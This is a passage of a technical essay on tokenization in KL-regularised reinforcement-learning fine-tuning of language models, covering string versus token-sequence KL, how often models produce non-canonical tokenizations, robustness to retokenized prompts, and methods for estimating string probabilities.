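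*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that per-token KL can add up to different totals for the same content, and lists dividing by sequence length among the remedies. The total does depend on the tokenization, but extra tokens don't necessarily increase it, because a token with the same probability under both models adds zero. Dividing by length makes the optimum depend on token counts, since a two-token response is penalized for only half of its log-ratio. With the original rewards and β = 1, the best policy under this averaged penalty writes 7.2% of its "ab"s as [a, b], up from 2%.

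Where the penalty enters the training code also matters. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes the optimal next-token probability as the reference model's, reweighted by a value that accounts for both the final reward and the KL the policy will incur before reaching it. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, the gradient of the full KL correspondingly has two parts. One changes the next-token distributions at the prefixes the policy visits, and the other changes which prefixes it visits. Putting a KL term directly in the loss gives only the first part.

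In the "ab"/"c" example this makes no difference, because the first token decides everything. For an example where it does, let [a] be followed by either b or c, and let the reference model give [ab] 0.49, [a, b] 0.01, [a, c] 0.01 and [c] 0.49. Only "ab" earns the reward. The true optimum still writes 2% of its "ab"s as [a, b]. Suppose the loss contains the exact next-token KL at each position, but the KL term ignores the policy's effect on which prefixes come up. The choice of first token then reflects the expected reward after [a] but not the KL incurred there by favoring b over c, so the policy chooses [a] too often. Training converges to writing 2.2% of "ab"s as [a, b] for β = 1 and 3.9% for β = 0.1.

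*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. In its experiments, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. These tests scored answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain, if any, had to do with segmentation.

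Samples from another model break the assumption too. Tang and colleagues trained a small tabular policy on responses drawn from the reference model, using the usual KL-regularised gradient, and it did not converge to π\*. The chain rule for KL also doesn't hold for such samples, since it requires prefixes sampled from the policy itself. Discounting, which gives later tokens less weight, causes a similar problem, because Brown and colleagues' equivalence between the token-level and whole-response views holds only without it.

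### Policies with limited freedom

Korbak and colleagues note that π\* may lie outside the set of distributions a given language model can represent. The best policy is then the closest distribution it can represent, and which one is closest depends on the divergence.

As an extreme case, suppose fine-tuning can adjust only one number in the "ab"/"c" model, the score of [a] as a first token. The only way to write "ab" more often is to write it in two tokens. Under the string KL, the best policy still writes "ab" 73.1% of the time, with 64% of those "ab"s written as [a, b]. Under the token-sequence KL, the best policy writes "ab" only 50.3% of the time, because the penalty on segmentation blocks nearly all of the improvement in the text.

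A large network has far more freedom than this. But it uses the same weights for all prompts and positions, so some changes in wording may still come with changes in tokenization. When they do, the token-sequence KL penalizes both.

### What happens before training converges

The proof concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that widely used methods such as GRPO optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective.

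In an online forum, one commenter argued informally that the training update itself is also invariant to tokenization. An idealised step increases the sum of P(s) × Reward(s) over all complete outputs s, and tokens don't appear in that expression. The argument leaves out the KL penalty. The commenter noted that tokenization still affects how steeply the objective rises in different directions and which outputs the model explores, and that the samples must come from the full distribution at temperature 1. Lower temperatures favor likely tokens at every step, so choosing among three options at once no longer gives the same result as reaching those options through two successive choices. At temperature 0.5, the example reference model writes "ab" as [a, b] only 0.04% of the time instead of 2%.

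The limit about steepness matters most here. The objective is invariant, but a gradient step also depends on how the model represents its probabilities. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) proves that, for a tabular model, single steps generally differ between tokenizations.

The "ab"/"c" example shows how this affects segmentation. The policy has three softmax scores, starts at the reference model, and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1. The gradient for each score is proportional to that sequence's current probability, so the first step raises the score of [ab] by 0.245 and that of [a, b] by only 0.005, although both earn the same reward. After six steps the policy writes "ab" 72.3% of the time, close to the optimum, but the share written as [a, b] has fallen to 1.3%. The token-sequence penalty then brings that share back toward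 2%, but it takes more than a hundred further steps to reach 1.9%, and a run that stops when the reward levels off would end long before then.

Without a penalty, nothing reverses this drift. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as competition among groups of outputs and finds that, among equally good groups, the one with the highest starting probability eventually takes over. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) finds that idealised GRPO keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two correct outputs fixed. The results differ because the first paper's model follows the gradient on softmax scores, as in the example above, whereas the second uses a flow in which an output's growth rate depends only on its reward. Under the first rule, outputs that are already likely also grow faster. Neural networks don't train by exactly either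 rule, so the size and even the direction of the drift are hard to predict for a real run.

### Sampling noise and the pull of the penalty

Real updates use a handful of samples, so chance determines which tokenizations appear. If the policy produces [a, b] 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains it about 8% of the time. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), correct outputs that GRPO samples gain probability at the expense of correct outputs it doesn't. One tokenization of a correct answer can therefore gain probability at the expense of another. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model the result as random drift, which shrinks as the batch grows but isn't corrected by the reward.

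The token-sequence penalty does correct this drift. Suppose noise has doubled the share of [a, b] from 2% to 4%. The log-ratio of [a, b] is now 0.71 higher than that of [ab], so at β = 0.1 the policy's reward for [a, b], after the penalty, is 0.07 lower. The string KL would penalize both equally and let the drift continue. Rad and colleagues similarly argue that a KL over individual outputs restores the shares within a group of equally good outputs, while a coarser penalty doesn't. However, the correction is proportional to β. At β = 0.005 the difference is only 0.004, against a reward of 0 or 1.

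Some developers will see this as waste, because the penalty uses training signal to undo changes that no reader could notice. Others will see useful regularisation, because the reference model learned from canonical text and the pull keeps the policy near token sequences that both models handle well. In the ideal case the pull is harmless, since it doesn't lower the best achievable score, but it does harm when the policy can't change its wording without also changing its tokenization.

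## How language models treat non-canonical tokenizations

The size of the segmentation term depends on how often real models depart from the canonical tokenization and on what they write afterwards. Published figures on this frequency seem to conflict. Some studies find that non-canonical tokenizations have almost no probability, while others find that more than half of a model's samples contain one.

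### Probability on text that people wrote

The earliest studies compared the canonical probability of existing text with its string probability, which they estimated by sampling alternative tokenizations. Cao and Rimell did this in their 2021 paper on marginal likelihood, using Transformer-XL models trained on English and German text. According to Chirkova and colleagues' summary, switching to string probabilities barely changed perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on text similar to the training data, but improved it by 0.9–1.9% on less familiar text such as scientific preprints. Cao and Rimell's sampler relied on a probabilistic tokenizer, so their results might not apply to models that use byte-pair encoding.

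Chirkova and colleagues built a sampler that works with any tokenizer and applied it in 2023 to GPT-2 (126 million parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion, multilingual). They cut text into sequences of 800 tokens and sampled 30 tokenizations of each. The log-likelihood of the string was usually less than 0.5% better than that of its canonical tokenization. For GPT-2, the gap was 0.30% on news, 0.45% on Wikipedia, 1.56% on tweets and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, it ranged from 0.10% on French to 1.31% on Basque and 1.32% on tweets. The gap also depends on the model, since BLOOM's was only 0.23% on the same kind of speeches.

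Long, rare words account for much of the non-canonical tokenization. In the Wikipedia text, the sampler picked the canonical tokenization with probability above 0.999 for about 90% of words. For 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", that probability was below 0.5.

These percentages look small partly because the log-likelihood of a long text is a large number. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character. At four characters per token, an 800-token passage has 3,200 characters, so the gap is about 16 bits, and the canonical tokenization typically holds about 1/65,000 of the passage's string probability. BLOOM's gap on French works out to about 2.6 bits, so the canonical tokenization holds about a sixth of the string probability.

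The canonical tokenization of a short string usually has nearly all of the string's probability. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) tested Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mamba-130M on strings from a question-answering dataset, and the estimated string probability was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. The word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary, and the canonical one has nearly all the probability.

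All of these results are now history. The models are small by current standards, and most of them are several generations old.

### Non-canonical tokens in a model's own samples

A fine-tuning penalty, however, is an average over text that the model writes. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* also sampled from its models without a prompt and found that the share of samples with canonical tokenizations fell steadily as the samples grew longer. Most of the non-canonical samples were not in English, and many were code or text in languages that use Unicode characters.

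Some ordinary-looking English words were affected too. Gemma puts 0.518 of the probability of "tongueless" on the split [tongue, less] and 0.474 on the canonical split [tong, uel, ess]. The invented-looking word "Hypnopaturist" is a more extreme case, with 0.9948 of its probability on [Hyp, no, patu, rist] and only 0.0004 on the canonical [Hyp, nop, atu, rist]. The more probable split has a boundary after "Hypno", where an English reader would probably put one. Scoring only the canonical split would understate the word's log-probability by 7.8 nats.

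Vieira and colleagues provide figures from which we can work out the canonicality rate Z of several models. They show that conditioning a model on canonical output lowers its log-loss by exactly −log₂ Z bits per string, whatever the test text. Their table of log-losses therefore also gives Z:

| Model | Reduction in log-loss (bits per string) | Implied Z |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 0.27 |
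| GPT-2 medium | 1.9–2.0 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8–0.9 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 0.38 |

By this measure, about two-thirds of Llama 3.2 1B's samples contain a non-canonical piece. The figures come from 2,000 samples per model, drawn without a prompt. The estimate settled after about 256 tokens for the Llama models but was still falling at the 1,024-token cutoff for GPT-2, so GPT-2's true rates are lower than those in the table.

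Fine-tuning uses prompts, and a prompt changes these rates a great deal. The best evidence on prompted models comes from Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. They had models translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, sampling 100 responses at temperature 1 to each of 100 prompts per task and language. These tasks leave little freedom in wording, so a model often returned exactly the same text several times, and they could compare its token count between samples. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German sentence with 26 tokens in one sample and 28 in another, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

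For two open-weight models, the researchers could check the tokens directly. They also ran both models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The table shows the share of responses whose tokenization was not canonical.

| Task and language of the response | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, English | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Rephrasing, German | 5.7% | 4.9% |
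| Rephrasing, Turkish | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Translation into German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Translation into Swahili | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| Translation into Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |
| Mathematics, English | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Mathematics, German | 22.3% | 29.4% |
| Mathematics, Swahili | 32.7% | 42.5% |

Short English responses are almost always canonical. The mathematics responses are the closest to those in reinforcement learning with a verifier, because the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the mathematics responses in German and Swahili contained a non-canonical piece.

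Commercial models also produce non-canonical tokenizations. In German, Chatzi and colleagues found identical texts with different token counts from every model they tested except gemini-2.5-flash-lite, and even that model produced a few non-canonical responses (under 1%). For gpt-5-mini, at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts led to identical texts with different token counts. Because providers charge by the token, one user could pay up to 15% more than another for the same German text. Several commercial interfaces reveal only the number of tokens, so these results miss different tokenizations of the same text that have equal token counts.

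The study covers only languages written in the Latin script. In most other scripts, tokens often encode at most one character, so many responses have only one possible tokenization.

### Why long samples are less often canonical

Chatzi and colleagues prove that, for the common types of tokenizer, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens the model adds next. A single departure from the canonical tokenization therefore makes the whole response non-canonical, and a longer response has more opportunities for one.

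The proof has exceptions because most tokenizers first split text into chunks at spaces and punctuation. Vieira and colleagues give an example from GPT-2. Two separate newline tokens are non-canonical at the end of a text, where the encoder would return a single double-newline token. If a letter follows, the encoder returns two separate newline tokens, making them canonical.

Non-canonical choices within a response depend on one another. In longer German translations by gpt-4o-mini, Chatzi and colleagues looked at words that first appeared with a non-canonical tokenization and later reappeared. In 88% of these cases, every later occurrence used the same non-canonical tokenization. In 10%, all later occurrences were canonical, and in 2% the model mixed the two.

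This repetition can make the segmentation term smaller than the number of non-canonical words would suggest. Suppose a response uses a word ten times, and the policy splits it non-canonically with probability 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the reference model. If both models chose each split independently, the ten occurrences would add 2.98 nats to the KL divergence. If both always repeated their first split, only the first occurrence would contribute, adding 0.298 nats. The total would be different if the policy repeated its unusual splits more consistently than the reference model does, but these studies did not measure that.

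### How a tiny gap and a frequent event fit together

The canonicality rate is an average of the same quantity that the early studies estimated, the canonical tokenization's share of the string probability:

$$Z=\sum_x \pi(\mathrm{enc}(x))=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\pi(\mathrm{enc}(x)\mid x)\right]$$

The two groups of studies therefore differ mainly in their texts and in how they express the result. Chirkova and colleagues divide a difference in log-probability by the log-likelihood of a human-written text, while Z averages the share itself over model-written texts.

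If a policy splits each word non-canonically with probability 0.001, independently of the others, then scoring only the canonical tokenization of a 1,000-word text lowers its log-probability by about 1 nat. That is about 0.025% of the full log-probability, which is around −4,000 nats at GPT-2's accuracy on Wikipedia. But the chance that a 1,000-word sample contains at least one non-canonically split word is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%.

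Now let the reference model make each of these splits with probability 0.0001. Its gap on human text is smaller still, at 0.1 nats. Each word adds a small KL divergence between the two models' choices of tokenization:

$$0.001\ln\tfrac{0.001}{0.0001}+0.999\ln\tfrac{0.999}{0.9999}=0.0014$$

Over 1,000 words, the segmentation term is 1.4 nats. At β = 0.1, this lowers the policy's reward by 0.14 on average, even though both models would have looked almost perfect when scored on canonical tokenizations of human text.

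The standard penalty estimate scores the tokens that the policy sampled. Each sampled non-canonical word adds ln(0.001/0.0001), or 2.3 nats, to the log-ratio of its response. In responses without one, tokenization contributes slightly less than zero. This makes the estimate noisier, because a few rare tokens account for most of the extra penalty.

The segmentation term is zero if both models split words in the same way, no matter how low the canonicality rate is. The term depends on whether fine-tuning changes that rate or the kind of split.

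By the data processing inequality, a policy that never produces non-canonical sequences has a token-sequence KL of at least −ln Z, where Z is the probability that the reference model produces a canonical sequence. Based on the measured rates, this minimum is 0.002 nats for Llama 3.1 8B rephrasing English text, 0.59 nats for Qwen2.5 7B translating into Turkish, and 1.04 nats for Llama 3.2 1B sampled without a prompt. A developer can probably ignore this minimum when fine-tuning on short English answers, but not when training on Turkish translations.

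### Do larger models produce fewer?

In a 2026 online forum discussion, one commenter reported that 0–5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, and almost none were for English prompts. The rate fell with model size, clearly within model families and less clearly between them. The researchers who had started the discussion saw no such decline in their own samples, including some from Qwen3-30B, with or without a prompt. Their prompted responses stayed canonical for longer than unprompted ones but began to deviate at around 512 tokens.

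The commenter counted tokens and the researchers counted whole generations, which could explain much of their disagreement. Suppose a larger model halves the per-token rate of non-canonical pieces from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the choices are independent, the share of 2,000-token generations with at least one such piece falls only from 98% to 86%.

The rates implied by Vieira and colleagues' table also count whole samples, and they show no steady trend with model size. GPT-2 large is canonical more often than the two smaller versions. Llama's rate rises from 0.35 at 1 billion parameters to 0.55 at 3 billion, then falls to 0.38 at 8 billion, although the 8-billion model belongs to an earlier release. A decline per token as models get larger is plausible, but none of these measurements covers the largest models of late 2026.

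The prompt can matter more than the model's size. The same commenter asked Llama 3.2 1B to write "key" immediately followed by "board". In all eight responses that contained "keyboard", the model wrote [key, board] instead of the canonical single token. A model that almost never splits common English words will do so if the task leads it to build a word from parts, so rates measured on one set of prompts poorly predict the rates on another.

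### The reference model after a non-canonical prefix

Once the policy has produced a non-canonical token, all later terms of the penalty depend on how the reference model continues from that exact sequence. This can differ from how it usually continues the same text. Let x be the text so far, y the text that comes next, and assume that a token ends where x ends. The reference model's continuation of the text is then an average over the ways of reaching it:

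$$\rho(y\mid x)=\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{dec}(t)=x}\rho(t\mid x)\,\rho(y\mid t)$$

Here ρ(t | x) is the probability, given the text x, that the reference model produced it with tokenization t. The canonical tokenization usually has most of this probability, so the average is close to ρ(y | enc(x)). The per-token penalty instead uses ρ(y | t) for the tokenization that the policy produced, however rare it is under the reference model.

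For example, suppose the reference model writes "ab" as [ab] 98% of the time and as [a, b] 2% of the time. After [ab] it continues with "d" 90% of the time and "e" 10% of the time. After the unfamiliar [a, b] it chooses "d" only 30% of the time. Its probability of "d" given the text is

$$0.98\times0.90+0.02\times0.30=0.888$$

A policy that writes "d" 90% of the time after either tokenization continues the text very much as the reference model does, with a KL divergence of only 0.0007 nats between the two continuations. But when the policy has written [a, b], the penalty compares its 90% with the reference model's 30% after those tokens, and the divergence is 0.794 nats. The policy is therefore penalized for continuing the text in the way the reference model nearly always does.

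Most of this penalty comes from the segmentation term, even if both models split "ab" in the same proportions. The term compares the models' probabilities for each tokenization given the complete text, and the text after "ab" is evidence of how "ab" was split. When the complete text is "abd", the reference model has used [a, b] only 0.7% of the time, because it rarely produces "d" after that split. For the policy, the share is still 2%.

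The size of this effect depends on whether real models continue sensibly after non-canonically tokenized text. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that retokenize the prompt.

### Models that read retokenized prompts

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with prompts tokenized canonically, randomly into finer tokens, and with one token per character. With random tokenizations, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its canonical performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Models with better canonical scores were more robust, and performance generally fell as the tokenization became finer.

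The models did better on some tasks with non-canonical tokenizations, even though they were trained on canonical ones. Llama 3.1 normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. Grouping them from the right raised its accuracy on 10-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into single characters raised its accuracy at describing what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%.

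This robustness largely disappears in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. After prompts split into characters, base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 produced barely readable text with spellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues argue that the models recognise the words but treat the odd splits as misspellings. As evidence, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B both repeated over 90% of retokenized words correctly, but scored close to chance at telling a misspelled word from one with an unusual tokenization. On this account, the base model continues in the style of a text full of errors, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the instruction looks like.

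To find out what instruction tuning contributes, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its responses to retokenized prompts. The share was high only when the model was trained to treat the prompt as someone else's turn. Normal instruction tuning, which does this, gave 0.786. Training without any marker between instruction and response gave 0.070, and training with the markers but using the beginning of the response as the "instruction" gave 0.181.

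These results are hard to apply directly to a KL penalty because, in reinforcement learning, the non-canonical tokens are in the response itself, with no change of turn before the next token. High scores on retokenized prompts could therefore overstate how well a reference model handles a non-canonical prefix. However, these experiments retokenized the whole prompt, and milder changes did less damage. A policy usually splits only a few words in non-canonical ways.

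Zheng and colleagues also report that instruction-tuned models consistently respond in canonical tokens, even after non-canonical prompts. But Chatzi and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini usually repeated its own non-canonical splits within a response. The two findings are compatible if models copy the tokenization of their own text more readily than the user's. Neither study tested this directly. A base model is the riskier reference for the KL penalty because it seems more likely to assign low probability to a normal continuation after unusual tokens.

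*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compared retokenizing the prompt, adding typos to it, and ordinary temperature sampling as ways to get varied solutions to HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. For any number of attempts, temperature sampling solved the most problems, typos came second and retokenization last. Retokenization also left the most problems that the model was almost certain to fail. The paper attributes much of the advantage of typos over retokenization to the change in the prompt's text. This fits the idea that models treat two tokenizations of one text as nearly equivalent, although a lower success rate can also mean that the retokenized prompts led to worse code.

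### Robustness across languages

English is a favorable case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the average performance loss relative to canonical prompts, with the English results of Zheng and colleagues listed above the multilingual ones.

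| Model | Languages | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which lost about twice as much in the multilingual one. The benchmarks differ, so language is not the only possible cause. Within their study, however, Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into more pieces. They also note that trained refusals carry over imperfectly to non-canonical input.

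The position of the token boundaries affects performance, apart from any increase in prompt length. On one reasoning benchmark, the researchers kept only alternative tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length, and most of the loss remained.

Performance dropped somewhat less in larger models. From Qwen3 4B to 14B, the drop shrank from 14.6% to 10.8% on reading comprehension and from 21.1% to 16.2% on school mathematics. The 4B model often failed to follow instructions on two other benchmarks, so its results there provide little evidence about tokenization. The trend concerns how well models read non-canonical text, so it doesn't settle the dispute about how often they write it.

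Developers can also train models to be robust to non-canonical tokenizations. According to Zheng and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V3 randomly split some tokens that combine several punctuation marks during training, so at least one current model has seen some non-canonical text. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on up to 30 copies of each English question, in a mix of canonical, character-level and other tokenizations. Average accuracy across all 27 languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical prompts and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly tokenized ones. The relative loss from random tokenization stayed about the same, at 8.5% before training and 8.6% after. Training on 30 identical canonical copies instead produced most of the same accuracy gain, reaching 81.2% on canonical prompts and 73.7% on randomly tokenized ones.

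## Estimating the divergence over strings

To estimate the string KL from samples, a developer needs log[π(x)/ρ(x)] for each text x that the policy generates. Each probability is a sum over all tokenizations of x, and all but the shortest texts have an enormous number of tokenizations. Under Llama 2's vocabulary, the abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* has more than 10<sup>267</sup> tokenizations.

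### Counting is easy, summing is hard

Chirkova and colleagues use a small example with the vocabulary a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. The string "cab" then has four tokenizations: [cab], [ca, b], [c, ab] and [c, a, b].

We can count a string's tokenizations without listing them by using a graph with a node for each position in the string and an arrow for each token, running from the position where the token starts to the position where it ends. Every tokenization is a path from the start of the string to the end, and we count the paths by working backwards. For "cab", there is one way to finish from the position after "ca", using the token b. There are two ways from the position after "c", because ab finishes the string and a leads to the position after "ca". From the start, two paths begin with c, one with ca and one with cab, which makes four. The work grows with the number of arrows, not the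 number of paths, so a computer can count 10<sup>267</sup> tokenizations quickly.

If every token had a fixed probability, the same backward pass could add up probabilities. With a slightly larger graph, it also works for models in which each token depends only on the one before it. In a language model, however, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose the reference model gives these probabilities, and a response always ends after "cab":

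| Tokenization | Token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| [ca, b] | 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.02 |
| [c, ab] | 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.02 |
| [c, a, b] | 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.57 |

The sequences [ca] and [c, a] lead to the same node, but b has probability 0.20 after one and 0.50 after the other. The backward pass needs a single number for the rest of the string from that node, but that number depends on which sequence led there. An exact sum therefore has to follow each path separately.

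*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* proves that no shortcut works for every model unless some problems widely believed to be hard are actually easy. The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a string. Each clause in the puzzle lists up to three conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The string contains "abc" once for each variable, followed by "d" once for each clause, and the vocabulary is a, bc, ab, c and d. Each "abc" can only be tokenized as [a, bc], which stands for true, or [ab, c], which stands for false, so each tokenization of the string represents an assignment of the variables. The model in the proof gives the k-th "d" a high probability only if the assignment satisfies the k-th clause.

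A tokenization has a high probability exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether any tokenization exceeds a given probability therefore solves 3-SAT, so finding the most likely tokenization is NP-complete. For the sum over tokenizations, the proof penalizes failed clauses so heavily that failing assignments add almost nothing. With two variables and the single clause "A or B", the string is "abcabcd", and three of its four tokenizations satisfy the clause. Dividing the string probability by a known constant gives about 2.8, which rounds to 3. Computing the string probability is therefore at least as hard as counting solutions, which is #P-hard.

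These are worst-case results about a model built for the proof. They rule out a fast exact method that works for every model, but they are little help in predicting how well a sampler can approximate the sum for an ordinary model on ordinary text.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the sum from a few random tokenizations. It draws each tokenization t from a proposal distribution q(t | x), which produces only tokenizations of x, and weights it by ρ(t)/q(t | x). Dividing by q(t | x) corrects for how often q produces t, so the expected weight is ρ(x), provided q can produce every tokenization of x that ρ can.

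A simple proposal uses the language model itself with a one-step look-ahead:

1. Start at the beginning of the string with a weight of 1.
2. Get the model's next-token distribution and keep only the tokens that match the upcoming text.
3. Multiply the weight by the total probability of the tokens kept.
4. Draw one of them in proportion to its probability and move past it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the string, and return the weight.

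For "cab", the matching first tokens are cab (0.50), c (0.20) and ca (0.10), which total 0.80. The sampler picks [cab] with probability 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and returns a weight of 0.80. If it picks c instead, the matching next tokens are a (0.30) and ab (0.10), so the weight falls to 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. The sampler repeats this step until the tokens spell "cab".

| Tokenization | Chance of drawing it | Weight |
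|---|---|---|
| [cab] | 0.6250 | 0.80 |
| [ca, b] | 0.1250 | 0.16 |
| [c, ab] | 0.0625 | 0.32 |
| [c, a, b] | 0.1875 | 0.16 |

The average weight is 0.57, as it should be, but no single weight is close to 0.57 because the look-ahead covers only one token. The model often begins with c because many other words do, and the sampler doesn't account for c being a poor start for "cab". It picks the canonical tokenization 62.5% of the time, although that tokenization has 88% of the string's probability.

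The weights of independent words multiply, so the spread grows quickly with the length of the text. For one "cab", the variance of the weight is 0.28 times the square of its mean. For a text with twenty independent words like it, the variance is about 130 times the square of the mean, so a usable estimate takes hundreds of samples. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports a sign of this in real models, where the estimates furthest from the canonical probability came from sets of samples that didn't include the canonical tokenization.

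Chirkova and colleagues reduce the spread by looking further ahead. They cut the text into blocks, roughly one per word, score up to 128 tokenizations of each block given the tokens chosen so far, and draw one in proportion to its probability. If "cab" is a single block, the proposal matches the model's own conditional distribution, and every sample returns exactly 0.57. Each sample requires up to 128 model evaluations per word. The method must also process the blocks in order, whereas ordinary scoring handles all tokens in parallel. If a block has more than 128 tokenizations, the method ignores the rest, which lowers the estimate slightly. Chirkova and colleagues intended the method for analysis rather than production.

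### The logarithm adds a bias

KL uses log ρ(x), and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of ρ(x) is too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm is concave. An underestimate of ρ(x) lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. For "cab", the log-weight of one sampled tokenization averages −0.783, while the correct value is ln 0.57 = −0.562.

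The string KL is computed from the difference between two such logarithms. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of the first token cab to 0.60 and lowered the probabilities of ca and c to 0.05 and 0.10, with later token probabilities unchanged. The policy's string probability is then 0.635, and the true log-ratio is ln(0.635/0.57) = 0.108. With one sampled tokenization per model, the policy's log-weight averages −0.586, so the estimated log-ratio averages 0.197, almost twice the true value.

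The estimate is too high here because the reference model's weights are noisier than the policy's, so the log of its estimated string probability is further below the true value. Swapping the two models makes the true log-ratio −0.108 and the average estimate −0.197, which is too low. In general, the sign of the error depends on which model's string probability is harder to estimate. The estimated KL might therefore rise during training only because the reference model's tokenizations have become harder to sample.

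Averaging K weights before taking the logarithm shrinks the bias roughly in proportion to 1/K. With ten tokenizations per model, the estimated log-ratio averages about 0.116. Averaging the logarithms of ten separate estimates would reduce the noise but leave the bias unchanged.

An improvement that takes less computation is to score the canonical tokenization directly and use sampling only for the rest. The estimate is then ρ(enc(x)) plus the weight of the sampled tokenization, or plus zero if the sample is canonical. For "cab" this is 0.50 plus a small random amount, and the error in the log-ratio falls from 0.089 to 0.007 with a single draw per model. The gain shrinks in long texts. In a text with twenty words like "cab", the fully canonical tokenization has only 7% of the total probability, so the estimate again depends almost entirely on the sampled part.

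### Bounds, and an estimate with one logarithm

Searching through the tokenizations gives deterministic bounds on the string probability ρ(x). The probabilities of the tokenizations found so far sum to a lower bound. Each unfinished branch can contribute at most the probability of its tokens so far, so adding these probabilities to the lower bound gives an upper bound. For "cab", only the branch [c, a] is unfinished after two tokens. The reference model's string probability is then between 0.54 and 0.60, and the policy's is between 0.62 and 0.65, so the log-ratio is between ln(0.62/0.60) = 0.033 and ln(0.65/0.54) = 0.185. The bounds widen for longer texts, which have far more unfinished branches.

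The token-sequence KL, which training already estimates, is an upper bound on the string KL. When the policy generates "cab", the log-ratio of its sampled tokens averages 0.134, while the true log-ratio of the string is 0.108.

There is also a way to move from one to the other. If tokenizations come from the policy's own distribution given the text, then

$$\frac{\rho(x)}{\pi(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\rho(t)}{\pi(t)}\right]$$

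because the factor π(t) cancels and leaves the sum of ρ(t) over the tokenizations of x. Averaging ρ(t)/π(t) over K tokenizations and taking minus the logarithm requires only one logarithm, so the bias has a known direction: the estimate is too high on average. With K = 1 it is the ordinary log-ratio of the sampled tokens, and its excess, averaged over texts, is exactly the segmentation term. With two tokenizations of "cab" the average falls from 0.134 to 0.124, and with many it approaches 0.108.

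The difficulty is getting more than one tokenization from π(t | x). The policy's sampled response provides one draw without extra computation. Getting others requires extra computation unless the policy writes the same text again, which is common for short answers but almost never happens for long chains of reasoning.

### Converting token probabilities into byte probabilities

Another approach converts the token model into one that predicts the next character or byte, then adds up log-probabilities along the text, which avoids sampling tokenizations. Bytes are convenient because there are only 256 of them and BPE tokens are usually strings of bytes.

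In their paper on character-level models, Vieira and colleagues do this with a covering. The covering of a piece of text is the set of token sequences that spell it out, possibly running past its end with the last token. Adding up their probabilities gives the probability that the model's output begins with that text. For the two "cab" models:

| Text so far | Covering | Reference ρ | Policy π |
|---|---|---|---|
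| c | [c], [ca], [cab] | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ca | [ca], [cab], [c, a], [c, ab] | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| cab | [cab], [ca, b], [c, ab], [c, a, b] | 0.57 | 0.635 |

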